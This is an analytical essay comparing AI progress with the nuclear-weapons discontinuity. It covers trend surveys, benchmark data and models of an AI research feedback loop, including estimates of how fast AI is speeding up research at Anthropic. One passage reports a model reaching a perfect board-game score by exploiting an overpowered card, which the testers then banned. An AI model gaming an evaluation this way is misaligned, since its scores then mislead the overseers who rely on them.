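AI Impacts, a research group, looks for evidence about AI in the history of other technologies. Its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* first compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years before nuclear weapons, the highest figure rose from roughly 0.5, for gunpowder, to about 2. For Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, it was about 4,500.

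The atomic bomb made thousands of years of progress at the previous rate in one jump. Explosive power per unit of weight had risen from 0.5 to 2 in about 1,000 years, doubling once every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 took just over 11 more doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at that rate. The fuller data used by AI Impacts give about 7,000 years, and other reasonable assumptions about the trend still give more than 3,000. All these figures slightly understate the jump because the researchers counted the weight of the whole bomb but, for older explosives, only the weight of the explosive itself.

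The same researchers then compared costs and found no clear jump. In 2014 dollars, the results were:

- TNT: about $10,500 per ton.
- An early atomic bomb, counting only the cost of making one more: about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent.
- An early atomic bomb, counting the whole project: about $111,000 per ton. This spreads a cost of $20 billion over the nine bombs that existed or had been used by the end of the 1946 tests, at 20,000 tons each.

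These estimates are weak. The $16,800 figure relies on a remark by Charles Sweeney, who flew the Nagasaki mission and told an admiral before take-off that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The TNT price comes from a congressional hearing and leaves out the casing and assembly. AI Impacts had too few earlier prices to calculate how many years of earlier progress the jump equalled. Costs later fell a great deal, to perhaps $400 per ton under a 2013 American plan.

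Cost per ton may also be the wrong measure, an objection Katja Grace (2015) raises to her own group's comparison in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*. An atomic bomb needs one plane, but the same explosive power in small bombs needs many, and planes and crews seem to cost much more than bombs. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey studied the damage in Japan after the war and estimated that it would have taken 220 B-29s carrying conventional bombs to do the damage that one B-29 did at Hiroshima.

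The survey's figures also complicate the objection. The 220 planes would have carried only 2,100 tons of bombs, while the Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tons of TNT. The planes would have needed less because many small bombs spread their energy over a city more evenly. Cost per ton therefore makes the atomic bomb look cheaper than it was for the damage it did. Most of the planes would also have come back. In ten days of fire raids on Japanese cities in March 1945, the Americans lost 22 aircraft in 1,595 sorties. At that rate, a raid by 220 bombers would have lost about three.

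By 1945 the United States could destroy Japanese cities without the atomic bomb. In March, over 330 B-29s set fire to Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people, probably at least as many as died at Hiroshima (Wellerstein, The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2014). The bomb let an air force destroy a city with one plane, and so attack many cities at once. This would matter most against an enemy with strong air defences, since only one bomber would have to get through to each city.

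Almost any invention seems gradual on at least one measure, so finding a smooth trend is poor evidence that a change was gradual in the ways that matter. It is better to choose a measure that fits the question. A general planning a war would care how many cities one bomber could destroy, and on that measure the bomb was a huge jump. A finance ministry comparing the price of explosive power would have seen nothing remarkable in 1945.

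### Two kinds of suddenness

People who use the bomb as an analogy for AI often confuse two kinds of suddenness, which *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes. A single bomb explodes suddenly because little happens until there is enough fissile material in one place, and then the reaction runs much faster than people can act. Progress in explosives was also sudden, because the best explosive of 1945 was thousands of times more powerful than the best of 1940. Grace points out that Yudkowsky's comparison of AI progress with a nuclear pile concerns only the chain reaction, so it gives no reason to expect AI to arrive as abruptly as nuclear weapons did.

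Grace's main argument is that the historical jump in 1945 came from a new source of energy, not from the chain reaction, which chemical explosives also use. Splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium releases about 80 million megajoules, whereas a kilogram of TNT releases 4.6. Physicists know of no energy source in between, and she thinks this gap has "no obvious analog in AI".

A nuclear bomb needs a critical mass, so weak ones may have been impossible and progress may have had to jump. Grace answers that nobody knew critical mass mattered until after fission was discovered. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually between 1938 and 1945, each of those years would still have brought about a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

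A few weeks later, Grace gave critical mass a larger role in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015). New technologies usually start out poor. For example, the first jet cars to beat cars with piston engines did so only narrowly, then kept improving. Grace argued that nuclear weapons could not start out this way, because a bomb too small or loose to be powerful would not explode at all. A reader objected that weak nuclear bombs do exist. The Davy Crockett, a later American weapon, had the power of only about 10 tons of TNT, and a badly made bomb can explode with much less power than intended.

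Weak nuclear explosions are possible, as Frisch and Peierls had shown for slow neutrons. But even the Davy Crockett, whose projectile weighed about 35 kilograms, was almost 300 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. In 1945 there was also hardly any reason to build a weak bomb, because enough uranium or plutonium for a weak explosion would have cost nearly as much as enough for a strong one.

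Paul Christiano (2018), in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, calls the case for a discontinuity here much stronger than for any other technology. This is a significant concession, because Christiano, an AI safety researcher, generally expects AI progress to be continuous. He gives three reasons why the bomb was exceptional:

- Physics offers only a few kinds of stored energy, and the gap between chemical and nuclear energy is huge.
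- The outcome of a war depends heavily on how much energy a weapon carries for its weight. Nuclear power stations use the same energy source but don't seem to have caused a major discontinuity.
- A chain reaction makes it hard to build a nuclear weapon that is worse in any way except being more expensive. A cheaper, weaker version was not available.

If he is right, someone can expect most technologies to improve gradually and still treat the bomb as an exception. AI could be a similar exception only if there were a comparable gap, with no useful systems before it. Neither Grace nor Christiano proves that no such gap exists. Physicists could measure the energy in a uranium atom before anyone built a bomb, but nobody can yet measure in advance how much a new method will add to an AI system's abilities.

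Christiano also gives a less abrupt timeline. He roughly estimates that the United States took four years to build the bomb and another four before atomic bombs were clearly cheaper than conventional bombing. The country had only a small stockpile for most of its monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, and over 100 bombs by 1950. A reader of his post used this delay to argue against the nuclear comparison, since a developer can copy software almost immediately. But that difference could make AI's effects more sudden than the bomb's if there are enough computers to run the copies.

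### How often technologies jump

The bomb alone cannot tell us how common such jumps are. The explosives study was one of many in a larger investigation by AI Impacts, which covered 37 technological trends. The researchers called a discontinuity "large" if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and "robust" if it was clear that the earlier trend would not have predicted it. They found ten events that met both conditions:

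- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC, for the height of structures
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, in 1858, for the size of ships
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, in 1858 and 1866, for the speed of sending a short message
- the Paris Gun, in 1918, for the altitude humans could reach with a projectile
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, for the speed of crossing the ocean
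- the George Washington Bridge, in 1931, for the length of a bridge span
- the atomic bomb, in 1945, for explosive power by weight
- the first intercontinental missile, in 1958, for the speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic
- a ceramic superconductor, in 1987, for the temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance

About a third of the trends had at least one of these jumps. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, or about 1% in a decade. Though rare, the jumps made up about 14% of the progress in an average trend.

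Even these rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers mostly studied trends in which they or others suspected a jump. The size of a jump also depends on the shape they assumed for the earlier trend. If the size of ships had been growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. If growth was already shifting to a steeper curve, as the data for British warships suggest, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The researchers describe much of their data as somewhat unreliable.

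Several of the ten jumps also mattered less than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* lost money and never filled its holds. The first transatlantic cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have carried a message of more than about 1,400 words faster. Jumps were much more common in particular features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. This fits Grace's guess that progress is usually smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search harder for small improvements there. She says the full cost of delivering a nuclear attack may be an exception.

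The first transatlantic flight shows that steady progress can produce a sudden jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ships. Someone tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted the jump. AI may cross a similar threshold if it improves steadily at most parts of a job but cannot replace the worker until it can do the last part.

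The survey included two measures of AI progress, in chess and in recognizing images, and found no large jump in either. Two trends are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth, and both predate today's language models. The researchers also found that sharp changes in the rate of progress tended to coincide with discontinuities of some size, which would matter if AI progress did jump. This happened in 14 of the 15 trends whose rate changed sharply at least once. The bomb fits the pattern, because explosive power did not return to its old slow trend after 1945. By 1960, Grace reports, the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT by weight.

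## Whether AI's abilities arrive piece by piece or all at once

In April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu based their forecast for the automation of remote work partly on how many major abilities AI had gained, how much computing power each had taken, and how many were still missing. On this view, the missing abilities will come slowly, one at a time. Others think developers already have a general method that can produce almost any ability, so the rest could follow quickly.

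### Counting abilities

Besiroglu explained the count in the interview with Patel. It starts from training compute, the number of calculations that go into building a model. In about a decade, the compute behind the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, or between one and ten billion times. In that time AI had gained perhaps three major abilities:

- playing complex games such as Go and Dota, mostly between 2015 and 2020
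- using language fluently
- abstract reasoning, including coding and mathematics

That is about one ability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of computing power. Besiroglu suggested three that might still be missing: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and other media as fully as a person does. At that rate, they would take another nine orders of magnitude. But he and Erdil thought computing power could grow by only three or four more before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizable share of world output. That would be enough for about one more ability, and the others would have to wait for better methods or a bigger economy. This estimate doesn't lead directly to Erdil's date of 2045, but it explains why he did not simply extend the recent pace.

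A count of three depends on how abilities are divided. Someone who treated coding and mathematics as separate abilities would count five for the same compute, and someone who thought reasoning was just a better use of language would count two. The compute needed for each ability also seems to vary. Patel objected that developers had turned language models into competent chatbots with about 1% more compute, and had then added reasoning with a small fraction of the total.

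Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy only because of the work that came before it. In 2015, a team that wanted to build a reasoning model would have needed tens of thousands of advanced chips and tens of trillions of words and word fragments to train on. It would also have had to make the model much faster, since few people would use one that took hours to think. He expected the ability to act independently to look simple in hindsight too, after years of similar groundwork. Watt's engine similarly had to wait for Wilkinson's boring machine. But Besiroglu didn't show how much of this groundwork was still missing in 2025. The chips, text and faster models that made reasoning possible are also useful for almost any other ability, which is a reason to expect the next one to need less new groundwork.

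Erdil and Besiroglu's second reason to expect a long wait was Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI often does well at what people find hard and badly at what they find easy. On a podcast for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil gave an evolutionary explanation, which he and his colleague Matthew Barnett illustrated with chess and flat-pack furniture. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power, counting software improvements as extra power, to get from the level of a club player to that of a world champion. Human brains don't differ nearly that much in size or energy use, so evolution can't have optimised them for chess. But almost everybody can assemble furniture, which suggests that the skills involved have been evolving for a very long time and will be hard for AI to match. Erdil thought the same was true of planning, common sense and adapting to changed circumstances,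 and that most jobs depend on these skills.

### One general method

The opposing view is that the three abilities on Besiroglu's list were never really separate. Most of the progress since 2012 has come from one method, training large neural networks on a lot of data with a lot of compute. Aschenbrenner thinks the resulting models are already more capable than they appear, and that simple limits hold them back. He calls removing such a limit "unhobbling". For example, a developer can let a model work through a problem before it answers, give it tools, or show it the emails and documents a new employee would read. If he is right, the missing abilities are mostly there already, and a few fixes might release several of them at once.

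Besiroglu answered that people could have said the same about AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero was impressive, but researchers who tried to extend its method to mathematics at the time did not get far. Patel thought language models were different because they already had some ability in almost every field, so developers had something to build on.

OpenAI published a clear case of unhobbling a year later. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored only 7.8% on the private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness, the software connecting the model to the games, deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once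 the record grew too long. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The next model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026 and makes it possible to compare unhobbling with training. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% on the private games with the old harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. Better memory settings roughly tripled the older model's score, while GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as much as the older model on the same settings. Unhobbling helped a lot, but whatever OpenAI changed in training helped more.

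### Insights, content and chimpanzees

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had an earlier version of this argument in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depends on a few deep insights, so a small team that found the last of them could build a system that soon outperformed everyone else's. Hanson thought that intelligence consists mostly of a large amount of knowledge and many particular skills, and that no team could assemble these much faster than the rest of the world. He therefore expected many groups to improve AI gradually and to borrow from one another.

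Language models fit neither prediction well. The method behind them is simple and general, as Yudkowsky expected, but it works because people had already written trillions of words for the models to learn from, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Their disagreement is now about where the content for the missing abilities will come from. Erdil told Patel that many human skills lack good training data. In mathematics and coding, a computer can check the answer, so developers can give a model a great deal of practice. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a manager handled a difficult client well. A general method could therefore produce abilities years apart, starting with those that are easiest to practise.

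Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same structure, and the two lineages separated only several million years ago. Yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees have barely any technology. If a modest change to the brain made this much difference, a modest improvement in AI might too.

Paul Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay, that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution had not selected for it, and that our ancestors improved quickly once it did. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can, so he argued that they should pick up easy improvements as they go and leave no large gap to cross at once.

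Erdil gave Patel a different explanation for the human case. People can use language to learn what others already know, while other animals have to learn almost everything from their own experience. AI systems have had human writing from the start, so they have already made this jump. Patel suggested that another might come, because AI systems can make exact copies of what they know and share them with each other, which people cannot do.

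Christiano's reply works best for abilities that developers measure and care about. An ability they have neglected could still improve suddenly once they start working on it. This may have happened on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. R&D World reports that the leading model scored 0.50% in the first rankings, and within months Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions.

### Jumps, bends and steady lines

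Researchers once thought they had direct evidence of sudden abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that small language models failed completely at some tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, and that larger ones abruptly succeeded. They called these abilities "emergent". A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that much of the effect came from the scoring. If a model has to get ten steps right and has a probability p of getting each one right, it succeeds with probability:

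p¹⁰

As p rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, the success rate goes from 11% to 35% to 90%. The model improves steadily at each step, but anyone who marks only the final answer sees a leap. Employers often care about the final answer too, so such a leap can matter even if nothing sudden happened inside the model. Both papers are about models that are now very old, and later measures cover a much wider range of ability.

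The best known of these comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of roughly this form:

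probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

Epoch AI takes another approach and combines the results of many different tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table puts its figures beside the time horizons that Understanding AI collected from METR:

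| Model | Released | Time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 162 |

Both measures began rising faster in 2024. The best index score rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary language models. It has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that growth on the METR measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, as Patel said in 2025, it would now double every five. Epoch AI has also warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

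Since GPT-4, the index has had no jump as large as those in the history of explosives or bridges. The biggest came in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous best score by 6.6 points. That equaled a little more than a year of progress at the earlier rate, while the atomic bomb equaled thousands of years of progress in explosives. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that another apparent jump, in early 2026, was well within the margin of error for the existing trend. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice the estimate for a model two months older. At an 80% success rate, the model was on the trend or slightly below it.

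These measures might not show a jump if one happened. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the tests contain too few tasks that long. METR added the warning in May 2026 and had not updated the page again as of October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The Epoch figures run only to August 2026, before Astra, when Claude Fable 5 still held the record. Its score was slightly below the trend line, which passes through about 169 in early December.

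A deeper problem is how to measure the size of a step. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale has units that always represent the same amount of ability, as degrees do for temperature. The same models improve along a straight line on the Epoch index but along an exponential curve in METR's hours. Such measures can show which of two models is better, but whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the scale.

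AI's abilities seem to arrive in pieces, some of them suddenly. Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on unfamiliar games, which ARC Prize called a "step-function change". But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a broad index of intelligence from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which the score rose only from 60.9 to 61.2. Some results in particular fields more than doubled, such as one for scientific work on a computer, which rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, while others, including one in biology, hardly changed. AI Impacts found something similar in older technologies, where jumps were much more common in particular features of a product than in broader measures.

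METR also expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, although it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it studied. If AI's time horizon is 1,000 times longer in one field than in another, the second field is about ten doublings behind. It would reach the first field's current level in just over four years at five months per doubling, or in almost six years at seven months. So even very uneven abilities could arrive within a few years of each other, far sooner than Erdil's forecast implies. However, the same trend may not hold for work that nobody has found a way to score.

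### The 2025 predictions in December 2026

Erdil told Patel that AI could not book a flight properly in April 2025 but would probably be able to by the end of the year. By September 2026 OpenAI was offering Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars, and booking a flight takes little more than that. It is less clear whether AI could do it reliably by the end of 2025. Erdil did not think this ability would matter much, because travel agents spend most of their time on other things.

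Progress on longer tasks was faster than even the trend that Patel used to argue against them. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from o1's 40 minutes, it would have reached 2 hours and 40 minutes by February 2026. METR's estimate for that month was 12 hours. Erdil had already objected that METR's tasks are too neat to represent real research or office work, and METR largely agrees. It says that most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score, and that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result. An 8-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the way people often share the graph as if it did.

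Other tests of computer work show both fast progress and a lot left to do. On a test of business automation, Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, which covers a wide range of tasks on an ordinary computer, Astra scored 72.6% with partial credit and took about 40 minutes per task.

Besiroglu said it would change his mind to see AI download an unfamiliar game from the online shop Steam and play it to the end. The game had to be newer than the model's training data, with no tutorials or earlier versions the model could have read about. At the time, Claude could explain how to get through a cave in Pokémon and still spend days stuck in it. Later in 2025, Binksmith reported in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that seven AI agents, given a week to complete as many games as they could, won none.

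By the summer of 2026 AI had come close to passing Besiroglu's test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished a version of Pokémon using only what was on the screen. The same model won a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after its training data ended. That win does not quite meet Besiroglu's condition, because the first Slay the Spire is popular and people have written a lot about it. In autumn 2026 Epoch AI found that the best models won more than 90% of games on the easiest setting of that series but at most 20% on the hardest. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. Together, these results are most of the evidence Besiroglu had asked for about a year and a half earlier.

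Erdil was wrong about mathematics. He told Patel that no reasoning model had come up with a mathematical idea that was even slightly interesting, and Besiroglu thought such models were poor at finding new concepts. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best figure had been 246 for more than a decade, until a mathematician reduced it to 240 shortly before the announcement. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Erdil's mistake weakens the 2045 forecast less than one might expect, because Moravec's paradox predicts that AI will be good at mathematics, and he had also said that automating mathematics would not speed up the economy much when so many other things hold growth back. But it counts against his broader claim that reasoning models mainly draw on their vast knowledge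 and are rarely creative.

It is too early to judge the prediction about revenue. Besiroglu said he would change his mind if OpenAI earned around $500 billion a year. He gave it a 40% chance of earning $100 billion, but said that would not change his mind. Erdil expected about $12 billion in 2025, roughly three times the figure for 2024. Even if revenue kept tripling every year, it would not pass $500 billion until 2029.

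In a debate in November 2023, Erdil said it would take about 40 years for AI to do any job that a person could do remotely. By the time he spoke to Barnett about a year and a half later, he had shortened this to 30 years, and he admitted two mistakes. He had expected AI to take about twice as long to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the leading companies' revenue to grow much more slowly. He considered the second mistake more important, because customers pay for useful work. Barnett asked whether someone who keeps moving a forecast in the same direction should move it further at once. Erdil answered that he had not changed his mind often enough to conclude that he was biased.

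The evidence since then is a reason to move it again. At least two of the abilities Besiroglu listed as missing, doing long tasks and acting independently, improved a great deal in 20 months, while the count implied about one new ability every three years. But it isn't clear that AI has fully acquired either of them, and his list was only a set of examples. The results are stronger evidence against the pace Erdil and Besiroglu expected than against the idea that abilities arrive one at a time.

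### Whether anyone could see AGI arrive

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI, unlike the first nuclear test, will have no observable moment of arrival, partly because no definition of AGI works as a test for it. They see problems with definitions based on economic effects or test scores, and they object to definitions based on human-like thinking because nobody can directly observe whether AI thinks as people do. In May 2025, they described a hypothetical, much better version of o3 that would meet some definitions of AGI but still fail at many real tasks.

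Astra looks a lot like that imagined model. It scored 99.9% on one of the tests that ARC Prize designs to measure the gap between AI and AGI. ARC Prize still said that it was not calling Astra AGI, because the games in the test are small and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. The size of the achievement was also open to dispute. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its first report compared Astra's 99.9% with the older model's 7.8%, although the two had used different harnesses.

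Uneven abilities make such disputes likely, because each observer judges AI by the work they know. AI's abilities are uneven even within one field. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer who mostly had tasks of the first kind might reasonably have thought that AI could already do the job, while a colleague with the second kind would have seen little use in it.

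This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AGI as a whole, but individual abilities can still arrive at a moment that everyone notices, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did. The effects of AI also need not be gradual. If accountants, lawyers and engineers each need something different from AI, their work will change at different times. But if the same weakness holds AI back in all of these jobs, fixing it could make AI useful across many jobs at about the same time, even without an agreed date for AGI.

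The most plausible shared weakness is that AI learns little from experience after training. A new employee makes mistakes for a few months and then improves, but a model starts every task with roughly the same skills unless its developer retrains it. Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure and complicated board game. Its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that the best models showed no improvement over 30 games in a row, even though they could take notes. They stayed far below an expert's 20 points out of 21 and tried few of the possible starting decks, although the choice of deck made a big difference to the score.

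Astra then got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. In October, Epoch AI found that Astra had done this by exploiting one overpowered card, and banned the card. Finding such a card is an achievement, and the best models now score above the median human on average. But a high score could just as easily come from playing well at the start as from learning between games, and the old models' gains had come entirely from playing better at the start.

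## Whether AI research could set off a chain reaction

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

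Good's conclusion also assumes that as machines improve on their own designs, the improvements won't get smaller or take longer to find. If they did, progress would slow down even with no human holding it back.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI system to Fermi's nuclear pile in Chicago. The process dies out if each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, but grows by itself if the average is 1.0006, as in the pile. He also warned against using the pace of human AI research to predict how fast an AI system would improve itself. Physicists took years to learn how to build a pile, but that did not affect how quickly neutrons multiplied inside it.

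### A model of the feedback

Physicists could measure k for the pile, but nobody has measured an equivalent number for AI. Economists who study innovation do use a model that includes one.

Let A be the quality of AI software. A doubles when developers can build an equally capable model with half the computing power. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses a broader measure, effective compute, which also counts any increase in the computing power itself. Let R be research effort. A then grows at a percentage rate proportional to:

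Rᵃ × A⁻ᵇ

The exponent a measures the return to more effort. Doubling effort doubles the growth rate if a is 1 and raises it by 41% if a is 0.5. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If b is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% if effort stays the same.

While people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles whenever A does. The growth rate is now proportional to:

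Aᵃ⁻ᵇ

If b is 0.5 and a is 0.6, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If a is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 7% more time than the last.

The ratio a/b corresponds to k. When research effort doubles at a steady pace, software eventually doubles a/b times for each doubling of effort. When AIs do the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of software also doubles research effort, which leads to a/b more doublings of software. The table shows what happens if b is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

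| a | a/b | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7% more | 7.0 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | the same | 5.0 years |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% less | 3.7 years |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 29% less | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. The difference between 0.8 and 1.2 matters a great deal in the long run, but over ten doublings, raising the value from 0.8 to 1.2 only shortens the time from seven years to just under four. As with the pile, being slightly above the threshold doesn't make the process fast.

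Unlike the reaction in a nuclear pile, which dies out when k is below 1, software keeps improving when a/b is below 1, but more and more slowly. When a/b is above 1, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings in a finite time, about seven and a half years for a ratio of 1.2. No real software could do this, because at some point it would come close to the best that the hardware allows, and the formula would no longer apply.

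### Estimates of the ratio

Erdil, Besiroglu and their colleague Anson Ho, then all at Epoch AI, estimated the ratio in 2024 from the history of several kinds of software. Their best guesses ranged from about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish to about 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with wide margins of error. These estimates don't rule out an intelligence explosion, though Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel that they had little use for the idea. Their doubts rest more on the other things that research needs.

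In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They assumed that AI could already replace all human AI researchers, and they accounted for limits on how far software can improve. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

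A range from 0.4 to 3.6 includes both a chain reaction that dies out and one that grows explosively, and more data of the same kind may not narrow it much. AI companies have increased their staff, computing power and spending together, so it is hard to tell what each contributed. Past data also come from human researchers, and AI researchers may be better or worse at working in large numbers.

### What could damp the reaction

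AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. In its recent test of whether AI can invent a training method, Epoch AI gave each model the equivalent of 3,000 hours on one advanced chip. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If each agent ran an experiment of that size, they would keep 100,000 chips busy for more than five weeks. Most of these agents were doing smaller jobs, but the calculation shows how quickly a company could have more ideas than it could test.

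How much this matters depends on whether good judgement can replace experiments. Researchers who choose their experiments well need fewer of them, and more efficient software lets each one use less computing power. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so developers have to test them at full size. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to answer the question using data on staff and computing power at four AI companies. In one estimate, researchers and computing power could easily replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity was close to zero, which would mean that adding researchers achieves almost nothing without more chips. The data were too limited to show which estimate is right.

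The next limit is how much research can be done in parallel, which the economist Phil Trammell discussed for Epoch AI in July 2026. Adding researchers brings less than a proportional gain, because they duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for earlier ones. If a training run takes two months and the next experiment depends on its result, a million extra researchers cannot start that experiment sooner. In the model, this lowers the parameter *a*. When *a* is 0.4, ten times as many researchers make progress only two and a half times as fast.

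AI systems may lose less this way than people do, because copies can share exactly what they know. A company could also use better software to make each AI researcher think faster instead of running more of them, which would avoid some of the duplication. But copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas, and faster thinking does not shorten a training run.

Some data, such as clinical trial results, can come only from the physical world, and more AI researchers would not make it arrive sooner. This limit would slow progress in some fields far more than in AI research, where most experiments run on computers.

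### How fast research is moving inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

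Most of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the finding that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's previous estimate was 1.7, and METR got a higher figure by including newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

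The result depends on how the researchers do the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR could not tell why the last figure was lower. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

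A steeper line could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out one obvious explanation. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and seldom contributes on its own.

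Anthropic staff using the best internal model gave a much higher figure in informal polls, reporting that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the whole company's. If research effort really had risen twelvefold and progress had only doubled, *a* would be about 0.28, which would suggest severe bottlenecks rather than an approaching explosion.

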